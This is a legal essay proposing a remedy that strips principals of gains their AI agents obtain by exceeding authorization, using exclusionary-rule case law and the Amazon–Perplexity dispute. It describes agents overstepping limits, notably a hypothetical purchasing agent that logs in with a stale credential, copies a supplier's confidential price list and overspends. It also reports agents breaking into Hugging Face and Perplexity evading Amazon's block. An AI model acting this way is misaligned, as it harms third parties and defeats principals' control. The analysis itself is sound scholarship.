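# Barring Principals from Benefiting When AI Agents Exceed Their Authorization

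## What the remedy is and what an AI agent's overreach can gain

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as browsing websites, buying goods or running code, with little step-by-step direction from a person. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025; it ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) explains that the core of an agent is a language model, which splits a large goal into smaller tasks, keeps information in outside storage, and connects to other software to run a search, read a company's files or make a payment. Some agents can spend money or enter into contracts on someone's behalf, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) calls these "transactional agents."

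An agent with that much freedom sometimes exceeds its authorization, and the person or company it works for, its principal, may benefit. American criminal procedure deals with a similar problem through the exclusionary rule. When police search a house unlawfully, the rule generally keeps what they find out of the prosecution's case, so that the state does not benefit in court from its officers' wrong. An exclusion remedy would apply the same idea to AI agents by barring a principal from keeping or using what its agent obtained by exceeding its authorization.

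### Principals and permissions

A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI agent's principal could be the user who sets the task, the deployer that puts the agent to work, or the developer that trained the underlying model. If a traveler books a holiday through a travel site's agent, the traveler is the user, the site is the deployer, and the AI company that supplies the model is the developer. One organization can be all three, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

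*AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on American agency doctrine, describes a legal difficulty that arises because agency law presupposes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an AI agent does. These parties' interests can also diverge. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and buys at the higher price because the company that deployed it has a deal with that seller. A rule about "the principal" therefore has to specify whether it means the user, who gave the order, or the deployer, which benefited.

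Authorization is permission to act. A principal gives it through instructions and limits. Third parties also give it, as when the owner of a computer system decides who may log in or the owner of confidential data decides who may copy it. An AI agent overreaches when it acts outside the permission of its principal, a third party, or both.

In a case adapted from Riedl and Desai, an agent with a $100 limit spends $150 on a courier. It exceeds only its principal's permission and does not wrong the courier company. If a retailer asks its agent to collect prices from a part of a rival's website reserved for the rival's customers, and the agent does so, it exceeds only the rival's permission. An agent that reads a client's email exceeds both its own firm's permission and the client's if the firm has forbidden this and the client never agreed to it.

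An AI agent can exceed its authorization without malice. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes a "rogue" agent as one that may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorized scope. A principal cannot count on careful instructions to prevent this because, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), developers do not yet know how to make an AI system that reliably acts as its principal intended.

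The limits of an agent's permission are often arguable. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a human assistant whose employer wants an urgent document in a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning and doesn't say how to send it. The assistant picks a $150 overnight service over a $75 one. Agency law would probably treat the choice as authorized, because an agent's authority includes what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In a harder example from Kolt, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without specifying the platform, customers or methods of selling. Any rule that takes gains away from principals will produce disputes over cases like this, and a principal that writes vague instructions might hope to benefit from the vagueness.

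### The purchasing example

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to find and buy stock. The agent may spend up to $50,000 and may not enter other firms' systems. While looking for a good price, it finds an old but working login to a supplier's system. It logs in, copies the supplier's confidential price list, and then signs an $80,000 contract with the supplier for goods worth $100,000. The wholesaler later trains its pricing model on the list.

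The entry and the copying exceed both permissions, since the wholesaler had forbidden them and the supplier had not allowed them. The contract exceeds only the wholesaler's spending limit, by $30,000. The supplier agreed to sell, although it did not know what the wholesaler's agent had read. The training was a choice by people at the wholesaler, not an act of the agent, but it used material the agent had obtained by overreaching.

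Four kinds of benefit are at stake here, and they behave differently when someone tries to take them back.

- **Data.** The wholesaler holds a copy of the price list. It can delete the file, but its buyers may remember the prices.
- **Deals.** The wholesaler has a contractual right to the goods at $80,000. Undoing the deal affects the supplier as well, which may want the sale.
- **Money.** If the wholesaler resells the goods at their full value, it makes $20,000 before costs. Money is easy to count and easy to hand over, but someone must show how much of it came from the overreach.
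- **Trained capability.** The pricing model now sets better prices than it did before. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that once misappropriated information has gone into a model's parameters, the numbers that fix how the model behaves, the harm can be technically irreversible. At one end of the range of court orders it describes is the destruction of the whole model.

The improved model is a derived benefit, a gain that comes indirectly from overreach. Existing law does not treat such gains uniformly. Lemley (2023), writing on intellectual property, compares them to the "fruit of the poisonous tree", criminal lawyers' term for evidence that police find through an earlier illegal search. In trade secret cases, a plaintiff can recover the profits of any product that resulted from using the stolen secrets. In copyright cases, a plaintiff can get neither damages nor an injunction over a final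 product that does not itself infringe. Patent law falls somewhere between. The wholesaler's liability for its pricing model could therefore depend on whether the supplier claims the list as a trade secret or as a copyrighted document.

### How exclusion differs from compensation, punishment and injunctions

In Kolt's account, liability for unsafe AI agents aims to compensate the people they harm and to give the companies that build and run them a reason to be careful. Compensation serves the second aim only to the extent that the victim's loss matches the wrongdoer's gain. Suppose the supplier can prove a loss of $3,000, the cost of closing the old login and checking its records. A court awarding compensation would order the wholesaler to pay that amount, but the wholesaler would still be $17,000 ahead on the goods and would still have the model. Exclusion is based on what the wholesaler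 gained, regardless of how much loss the supplier can prove.

Punishment depends on blame. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should require AI agents to obey it, and the article's web version suggests that punitive damages might suit a developer that recklessly failed to build its agent that way. The wholesaler in the example looks much less culpable, because its agent ignored a clear written prohibition. A judge who weighed blame might impose no punishment, but a strict exclusion remedy would still take the list and the gains from it. Exclusion could only supplement fines and damages, however, because a reckless firm whose agent wrecks a supplier's database and gains nothing has no benefit to lose.

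An injunction can be hard to distinguish from an exclusion remedy. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a trade secret case in California, an employer obtained a temporary order that barred a former employee and his new company from using its information, or AI tools built with it. In July 2026 a federal magistrate judge found that they had violated the order by continuing to run AI agents that drew on the information, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). For trained tools, an order like this has much the same effect as an exclusion remedy, but it controls conduct only from the day the judge issues it. If the defendants had already earned money with the tools, a ban on further use would not by itself recover it.

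### Agency law without a legal agent

The terms "principal", "authority" and "agent" come from the common law of agency, which governs relationships in which one person acts for another. Lawyers generally do not think software can be an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American doctrine, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt accepts this as the apparent consensus, but notes that the Restatement limits its position with the words "at present" and that some scholars reject it. He uses agency law as an "analytic lens", together with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, to identify where delegation to AI agents goes wrong: the agent has information the principal lacks, its authority is open to interpretation, its loyalty is uncertain, and it may pass work to other agents.

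Desai and Riedl are even warier of the comparison. They treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to meet it, such as the interfaces that control what one program may do inside another. They apply the law "only by analogy" because they fear that calling software an agent could lead to legal personhood for software and a liability shield for its owners. Air Canada sought a similar shield after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer. It suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

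The two articles differ on how much new infrastructure AI agents require. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties designed for people will work on agents, and he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl think existing software controls already address many of the concerns. They also fault Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties with whom agents deal. This criticism is slightly unfair, since Kolt wants agents to serve interests beyond those of their users, but it matters for the exclusion remedy because in the purchasing example the principal gained and the supplier has the grievance.

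Both approaches leave the same gap, as the courier example shows. Riedl and Desai explain that if a human agent with a $100 limit spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. A software agent has no money to pay with and no career to protect. Unless the loss is assigned to a person or company, the victim bears it or nobody does. Agency law helps somewhat when a principal likes the result of an unauthorized act. As Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains, a principal that knowingly accepts the benefits ratifies the act, and the law then treats it as authorized from the start. But ratification, which determines who is bound by the act, does not stop the principal from keeping the proceeds.

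Ordinary liability may also not cover an AI agent's unauthorized acts. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority (apparent authority is what the principal's own conduct led others to believe the agent had). Agency law would then stop applying where AI systems are most autonomous. Kolt also quotes another scholar, Matthew Oliver, who adds that operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. An exclusion remedy would avoid this problem because lack of authorization would be the condition for applying it, and so could not be a defense.

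### Earlier proposals

Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed the exclusion remedy for AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest. They note that the law also controls behavior by cancelling the legal effect of an act, as when a court lets the victim of a misrepresentation withdraw from a contract, and they suggest such "nullification rules" for AI agents. If a lawless agent induced a person to sign a disadvantageous contract, that person could cancel it. Government directives from such an agent could also be void. The web version goes further, suggesting that Congress could void any official action by an AI agent, or substantially traceable to one, unless tests before deployment had shown that the agent follows the law.

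These rules would cover the wholesaler's contract if the agent's conduct was unlawful or otherwise objectionable, not merely over budget. They fit the other benefits poorly, because a court can declare a contract void, but a copied price list and a better pricing model have no legal effect to cancel.

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes adapting the "fruit of the poisonous tree" principle to copyright, so that a ruling that one AI model's training infringed copyright would have consequences for later models and datasets principally derived from it. Mukherjee and Chang worry that each new model trained on the output of an earlier one makes the original copying harder to detect. Their proposal covers trained capability, but it depends on a developer's infringement, whether or not an agent exceeded anyone's instructions.

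An exclusion remedy for AI agents combines older rules that each address part of the problem: the suppression of evidence, ratification, the law of unenforceable contracts, orders to give up profits, and orders to destroy models. Suppression is the only one that American courts built around the idea that an organization should not use what its own agents wrongly obtained.

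## How the exclusionary rule works in criminal procedure

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a house, police generally need a warrant, a judge's permission to look in a specified place for specified things. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime there. The amendment contains no remedy for a breach, so courts created the exclusionary rule. They extended it for about half a century and have mostly narrowed it since the 1970s.

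### How exclusion spread from papers to knowledge

The federal rule dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *Weeks v. United States* (1914). Police officers in Kansas City entered Fremont Weeks's house and took papers from his room, then returned with a US marshal, who took letters from a drawer. Nobody had a warrant. Weeks asked for his property back before the trial. The trial court ordered the return of whatever had no bearing on the charge but let prosecutors keep the rest, and the jury convicted him of using the mail for a lottery. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the trial court should have given the letters back. It reasoned that the Fourth Amendment "might as well be stricken from the Constitution" if officials could seize private letters and use them as evidence.

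*Weeks* protected the owner of the papers only against federal officials. It did not cover what the local police had taken on their own, because the Fourth Amendment did not yet apply to the states.

Federal officials tried to get around this ruling in *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). Agents had unlawfully raided a company's office and seized its books. When a court ordered the books returned, the government kept photographs and copies, then used what it had learned to demand the originals by subpoena, a legal order to produce documents. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that the Constitution protected only physical possession of the papers and left the government free to use their contents. Evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all," it wrote, although the government could still prove the same facts if it learned them from an independent source. The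 wholesaler in the purchasing example would be in a similar position if it handed back the price list but could still use what it had learned.

*Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) extended the rule to the states, which employ most American police. The Supreme Court later recounted that officers had forced open Dollree Mapp's door, kept her lawyer out, waved a false warrant, handcuffed her and searched the house for obscene material.

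In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), federal narcotics agents without probable cause broke into the living quarters behind a San Francisco laundry and arrested James Wah Toy. Toy's statements led them to another man, who handed over heroin. The Court excluded both the statements and the heroin from the case against Toy, so exclusion by then extended to drugs surrendered by a different person at a different address. The Court's test was whether the police had found the evidence by exploiting their illegal act or by sufficiently separate means.

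### What triggers the rule, and whose act counts

The exclusionary rule applies to evidence obtained by violating the Constitution, and a breach of an ordinary statute is usually not enough. Michigan Courts' *Exclusionary Rule*, a guide for the state's judges, describes a case in which a state office may have broken confidentiality laws by giving police a driver's insurance information. The appeals court allowed the evidence from the car because it found no indication in those laws that legislators wanted exclusion as a penalty. AI agents that exceed their authorization will mostly break instructions, contracts and statutes. If courts treated these breaches the same way, a legislature would have to write the exclusion remedy into law.

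The exclusionary rule also requires that the government committed the wrongful act. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). A company had dismissed J. C. McDowell for alleged fraud and taken over his office. While the company's detectives controlled it, someone blew open two safes and broke open his desk. The company took his papers and later gave a letter from the desk to the Department of Justice. A trial judge ordered the papers returned, "solely upon the ground that the Government should not use stolen property."

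The Supreme Court reversed the order. It held that the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and no federal official had taken part in the seizure or known of it until months afterward. McDowell could pursue the people who robbed him, but prosecutors could use the stolen papers. Justice Louis Brandeis, joined by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissented, stressing that the government's lawyer had kept the papers knowing they were stolen.

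Because of this private-search rule, the existing doctrine does not apply to a company's AI agent. The rule would also be a poor model for a new remedy. If the wholesaler could lawfully use a stolen price list as long as some other firm's agent had stolen it, firms would have a reason to buy from whoever was least careful. The trial judge's reasoning, although it did not prevail, is closer to what an exclusion remedy would require.

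### What is excluded, from which use, and who may object

When the rule applies, it covers the objects police seized, what they observed during the search, and evidence derived from either. But it bars little more than the prosecution's use of that evidence to prove guilt at a criminal trial, and the Court no longer repeats *Silverthorne*'s statement that such evidence shall "not be used at all." Justia's *Narrowing Application of the Exclusionary Rule*, a guide to the case law, lists the uses still allowed. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, may question a witness on the basis of an unlawful search. Federal tax authorities may use evidence that state police seized unconstitutionally. Officials may also use unconstitutionally seized evidence to deport someone or send a parolee back to prison. Even at trial, prosecutors may use excluded evidence to contradict a defendant's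 testimony, but not the testimony of other defense witnesses.

Only a person whose own rights the search violated may object, a requirement called standing. In *Wong Sun*, the Court excluded heroin as evidence against Toy but allowed it against Wong Sun, because the agents had not invaded Wong Sun's privacy to get it. The requirement follows from treating freedom from unreasonable searches as a personal right, but it can let the government benefit from calculated wrongdoing. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), as Justia describes it, the Court admitted evidence that federal agents had obtained by flagrantly violating one person's rights, knowing that their target was someone else who could not object.

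The Court gave more weight to police incentives in *Brendlin v. California* (2007), which allowed a passenger to challenge the unlawful stop of a car. It reasoned that police could otherwise stop cars at random and use whatever they found against everyone but the driver.

### Three exceptions based on cause

Even when a defendant has standing, a court may admit evidence if its link to the unlawful act is missing or weak. The independent source exception applies when police also obtain the evidence lawfully and independently of the violation. In *Segura v. United States* (1984), officers entered a home illegally and seized evidence there the next day under a warrant. The Court admitted the evidence because the officers had based the warrant on information gathered before the illegal entry. The exception exists because exclusion should put police "in the same, not a worse, position" they would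 have been in had they obeyed the law, as Michigan Courts quote from *Nix v. Williams* (1984).

*Nix* concerned inevitable discovery. Police had improperly questioned a murder suspect, who led them to the victim's body, but a search party would have found it anyway. The Court admitted the evidence about the body. Prosecutors who rely on this exception must show that police would more likely than not have found the evidence lawfully, and courts watch for abuse. In a Michigan drunk-driving case, the state argued that police could have obtained a warrant for the blood sample they took without valid consent. The appeals court replied that this reasoning would defeat the warrant requirement, since any officer with probable cause could search without asking a judge. Both exceptions depend on what would have happened without the wrong, which is harder to establish for a trained AI model than for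 the search in *Nix*.

The attenuation doctrine allows courts to admit evidence that police found through their violation if the connection between the two is remote or was interrupted. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer unlawfully stopped a man, learned that he had an outstanding arrest warrant, arrested him and found incriminating evidence on him. The Court weighed three factors: the time between the violation and the discovery, any intervening events, and how purposeful or flagrant the violation was. Only minutes had passed, which favored exclusion. The Court still admitted the evidence because the warrant predated the stop and was unconnected to it, and because the officer had been "at most negligent."

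The order of events matters here. When Michigan police unlawfully detained a man, found contraband, and only then discovered a warrant for his arrest, the state's appeals court excluded the contraband because the warrant had played no part in finding it.

### Two reasons for exclusion, and what they imply about honest mistakes

In *Weeks*, the Supreme Court was concerned with the role courts would play by accepting the letters as evidence. It wrote that unlawful seizures "should find no sanction in the judgments of the courts," because judges have a duty to uphold the Constitution. Lawyers call this rationale judicial integrity. On this view, an officer's good intentions should make little difference, since the court would be relying on an unconstitutional search either way.

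The modern rationale is deterrence. According to the Michigan guide, the rule exists "to prevent, not to repair," by removing the incentive to ignore the Constitution. According to Justia, the Court absorbed the older concern for judicial integrity into this rationale during the 1970s, coming to hold that admitting tainted evidence damages a court's integrity only if doing so encourages further violations. If deterrence is the only purpose, excluding evidence achieves nothing when the officer had no reason to act differently, and it may let guilty people go free.

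In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court admitted evidence that officers had found under a warrant a magistrate should not have issued. It did so because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant, and excluding the evidence would have penalized them for the magistrate's error. Later cases applied this good-faith exception to officers who relied on a statute that a court then struck down, a precedent that the Supreme Court then changed, or a court clerk's faulty records. The officers' reliance must be objectively reasonable. The exception does not cover a warrant so vague that no competent officer could trust it, or one that police obtained by lying.

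The Supreme Court went further in *Herring v. United States* (2009) and excused a mistake by the police themselves. Bennie Herring had gone to a sheriff's office in Alabama to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator asked about outstanding warrants, and a neighboring county's database showed one. Officers stopped Herring as he left and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes, someone from that county called to say that a court had recalled the warrant five months earlier and nobody had updated the database.

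The arrest was unconstitutional, but five of the nine justices admitted the evidence. They held that courts should exclude evidence only when police conduct is "sufficiently deliberate that exclusion can meaningfully deter it" and culpable enough to justify losing the evidence. That standard covers deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes recurring or systemic negligence, but not one clerk's isolated mistake.

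Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent disputed the majority's view of deterrence. The law of accidents holds people liable for carelessness because the prospect of liability makes them careful, and she saw no reason to treat record-keeping differently. She also preferred an older view of the Fourth Amendment as a constraint on the sovereign, "not merely on some of its agents." Her approach would hold the state to the limits of its power regardless of which employee erred, whereas the majority's test depends largely on how blameworthy individual police employees were.

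Ireland tried the stricter approach for 25 years. *The Exclusionary Rule & Rights* (Clooney, 2023) describes how *People (DPP) v. Kenny* (1990) based exclusion on vindicating constitutional rights. An officer's ignorance was therefore no excuse, and the court excluded evidence from a search under a defective warrant even though the police had not known of the defect. A divided Irish Supreme Court abandoned that position in *People (DPP) v. JC* (2015), and prosecutors can now use the evidence if they show that the breach was inadvertent. Clooney criticizes the new test as imprecise and fears that results will depend on the views of individual judges.

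For AI agents, the choice between these approaches matters more than any of the exceptions. Under a test like *Herring*'s, the wholesaler could point to its written prohibition, argue that one unforeseen entry was at most isolated negligence, and probably keep the price list. Many cases of overreach will be similar, because principals seldom order it. A remedy with *Herring*'s threshold would therefore let principals keep the benefit in a large share of the cases it was designed for, so *Kenny* or Ginsburg's dissent would be a better model.

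### The rule applied to the purchasing example

The table sets each part of the rule beside its nearest equivalent in the wholesaler's case.

| Part of the rule | Criminal procedure | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unconstitutional search or seizure | The agent's entry into the supplier's system |
| Whose act counts | The government's, not a private party's | The AI agent's, treated as the wholesaler's |
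| What is excluded | Seized items and evidence derived from them | The price list, and perhaps the contract and the pricing model |
| Barred use | Proof of guilt at a criminal trial | Buying, pricing and training |
| Who may object | A person whose own rights police violated | The supplier |
| Lawful source | Independent source or inevitable discovery | Prices the wholesaler also had, or would have had, from a public catalog |
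| Weak link | Attenuation | Later profits that owe little to the list |
| Honest mistake | Evidence usually stays in | The wholesaler keeps the benefit if its precautions were reasonable |

The table omits the agent's $30,000 overspend because it wronged only the wholesaler. Courts draw a similar distinction in criminal cases. Police with a warrant must normally knock and announce themselves before entering a home. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), the Court refused to exclude evidence when officers had broken this rule. The Court explained that the rule is meant to protect life, property and dignity from a sudden entry, and has never protected anyone's interest in keeping evidence from a lawful search. By the same reasoning, a spending limit meant to protect the wholesaler gives the supplier no claim to exclusion.

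### Where the comparison weakens

Police want convictions and firms want profit. This difference favors the exclusion remedy in one respect, because the main argument for shrinking the exclusionary rule has been its cost to the public. When a court suppresses a pistol or a bag of drugs, a guilty person may go free, and people who had no part in the violation bear the risk. If the wholesaler loses a price list, it bears most of the cost itself. Some of the cost could still fall on others, such as customers who enjoy lower prices thanks to the better model, but it is hard to see it matching the "substantial social costs" that troubled the Court in *Leon*. Profit also comes in amounts, so a court could take part of it, whereas it must either admit a piece of evidence or exclude it. (Whether the loss would change a firm's behavior is an empirical question, and researchers have long disagreed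 about whether exclusion changes that of the police.)

The difference in how each side uses information is more damaging. A prosecutor who relies on a document has to produce it in open court, where the defendant can object and a judge can exclude it. Even the government's scheme in *Silverthorne* came to light because its lawyers had to ask for the originals. The exclusionary rule can allow many other uses of the same evidence and still protect defendants, because only a court can convict them.

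A company has no such checkpoint. The wholesaler's buyers could enter every negotiation with the supplier's prices in mind, without the supplier or a judge knowing. The pricing model could use the list to produce thousands of quotations without the list appearing in any of them. A bar on using the list in court would therefore hardly affect the wholesaler. To be effective, an exclusion remedy would have to bar commercial use generally and include some way to check compliance, such as records of what the agent copied and where the copies went.

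Police officers can learn the rule. An officer who sees a case collapse may search more carefully next time, and the test in *Leon* assumes this kind of learning because it measures an officer's conduct against what a "reasonably well trained officer" would have known. An AI agent, by contrast, has no stake in whether its principal keeps a price list, and it may have no memory of the lawsuit.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because suppression does not punish the officer either. The prosecution loses the evidence, and officers learn from this through training, supervision and department policy. A company can respond similarly by changing the agent's instructions, removing its access to old passwords or choosing a different model. One such change can correct every copy of the agent at once, which police training cannot do for officers. But the wholesaler may not control the model's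 training, and then it can only restrict the agent from outside.

The difference creates a problem for any test based on culpability. Courts have no settled way to decide whether software acted recklessly, so the test would have to examine the people who chose, configured and supervised it. *Herring*'s category of recurring or systemic negligence may be the most useful part of the decision here. Ferguson, in *The Exclusionary Rule in the Age of Blue Data*, points out that the Supreme Court has never explained how a defendant could prove such a pattern, and that without proof courts can dismiss each violation as an isolated error. He proposes mining data on police stops and arrests for these patterns. With AI agents the evidence could be easier to get, since a company can log every action an agent takes. A flaw in an agent that a firm runs 10,000 times a day is also unlikely to cause only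 an isolated error.

### When the police use an AI agent

If the principal is a police force, the exclusionary rule applies directly. Suppose a warrant lets detectives search a suspect's phone for evidence of drug dealing. They give the job to an AI agent, which also reads messages about a robbery. An officer who did this would have searched beyond the warrant, and the department could not rely on *Burdeau* to disclaim responsibility for the agent's search. No official took part in or knew of the search in *Burdeau*, whereas the police started this one.

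Two Michigan cases in the Michigan Courts guide suggest how a court might approach the harder question of good faith. In *People v. Hughes* (2021), police searched phone data for evidence of armed robbery, which their warrant did not cover, because a prosecutor had wrongly told them that they did not need a second warrant. The appeals court refused to apply the good-faith exception because a prosecutor belongs to the "law enforcement team" and is not a neutral judge on whom police may rely. In *People v. DeRousse* (2022), an officer searched barns that his warrant did not cover. His sincere belief that it did was not enough, because the prosecution had not shown that the belief was objectively reasonable.

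An AI agent that the police themselves run looks more like the prosecutor in *Hughes* than like a magistrate. The state would cite *Herring*, in which an officer relied on another department's computer records and the Court allowed the evidence. That argument would be strongest the first time an agent made a particular mistake. After several similar incidents, the department would struggle to call the error isolated.

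Recent rulings on automated surveillance concern systems that officers queried themselves. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a robbery obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 meters of a credit union. They narrowed the results in stages until Google identified three people. The trial court found the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that acquiring the location data was a search. It had agreed to consider only whether the police violated the Fourth Amendment, not whether good faith excused them. An AI agent could easily narrow such a list in the officers' place, and could request more data at each stage than the warrant allowed.

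Lower courts disagree about whether querying a license plate camera database is a search. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports on a deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, who looked up a passing car in Flock, a national camera network. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he knew only that the car had a California plate. In October 2026, federal judge Sara Hill ruled that the lookup was a search and suppressed the evidence later found in the car. A federal judge in California had held in September that querying the same database is not a search. If the California view prevails, an AI agent could run such queries constantly without triggering the exclusionary rule.

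Exclusion also does nothing for people who are never successfully prosecuted. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses *Williams v. City of Chicago*, in which a man spent nearly a year in jail after an arrest based on an alert from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound. An algorithm generated the alert, and a company analyst reviewed it. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, so there was no trial from which to exclude the alert. Williams sued, and a judge allowed his Fourth Amendment claims against the city to proceed.

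*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) anticipates AI agents that have more discretion than any of these systems and decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. The good-faith exception would be hard to apply to them because it depends on what a reasonable officer would have known about the search, and the agent, rather than an officer, would have decided to search.

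## Whose permission was exceeded, and who should lose the benefit

In a criminal case, only the prosecution can lose the evidence, and the Constitution sets the limits its officers must respect. With an AI agent, a court would have to decide whose authorization counts and which principal must give up the benefit before it could apply an exclusion remedy. A user, a deployer and a developer may all contribute to a single act, and a user may allow what a website forbids. American judges have faced versions of both questions in a dispute about online shopping.

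### The dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent

The AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, in July 2025. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy goods while the user is logged into an Amazon account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, exchanges data with Amazon, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

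Amazon's terms allow AI agents into only the public parts of its site and require them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet sent the same identifying text, called a user-agent string, as Google's Chrome browser, so Amazon could not tell the agent from a human shopper. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) said that it had blocked Comet and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that evaded the block.

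Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. A company can sue under it if the intrusion cost at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also had a commercial reason to object. McCarthy (2026) points out in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* that the company earns money from advertisements, product placement and upselling, which an agent with precise instructions will ignore.

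On March 9, 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts while the case continues. The user's consent was not enough, because she found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (PPC Land, *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, 2026).

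She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power ran a rival social network. Facebook users gave Power their passwords, and it copied their information to its own platform and used their contacts to market itself. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it.

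Chesney's order also required Perplexity to destroy all copies of Amazon customer data it had acquired through the disputed access, including copies held by web hosts and other suppliers, and to certify that it had complied. This comes close to an exclusion remedy, because the judge ordered the company behind an agent to give up what the agent had collected, without first working out what the data was worth or what its collection had cost Amazon.

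The destruction clause was narrower than a full exclusion remedy because it covered copies of data but not any revenue Comet had earned from shopping on Amazon. It was also an odd use of exclusion, because much of the data concerned customers who had asked for the Assistant's help. Amazon was therefore enforcing its own refusal against information those customers had chosen to share. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

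### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Chesney had asked whether Amazon authorized the access, but the panel first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers and concluded that it was the user.

The panel reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's statement that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." That left Perplexity and the user as the parties who could have accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and the panel held that these activities alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The same reasoning defeated the California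 claim.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. On Amazon's reading, prosecutors might have been able to charge ordinary shoppers with helping Perplexity break in. And the panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), one reason was that customers who chose to shop through an agent would blame the agent, not Amazon, for a worse experience.

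The judges could have described the same facts differently. According to a Stockopedia news story, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers itself. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

The ruling leaves open what happens when an agent runs on its provider's computers. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the panel's statement that it was not deciding whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry to Amazon's servers." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also warns that direct contact between the provider's servers and the website could change the result.

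Many agents already run on their provider's computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, carries out tasks on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. If where the software runs determines who accessed a website, a provider could shift responsibility to its users by moving the final step onto their laptops. The user would still receive the same goods, and the provider could still receive the same data. Providers could therefore easily avoid an exclusion remedy that depended on where the software runs.

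Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The panel had left room for a contract claim in its August opinion, writing in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

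### Which limits should count

The panel did not go beyond the question of access, so it did not decide whether the user's permission or Amazon's refusal should prevail. *Power Ventures* still favors the website on that point, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) is more favorable to users.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, looked up a license plate in a police database in exchange for money. His department's policy forbade such searches, but his job entitled him to use the database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. A person either may enter an area of a computer system or may not, and an improper purpose does not make permitted access unauthorized. The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can close the gate, or only a technical barrier such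 as a password.
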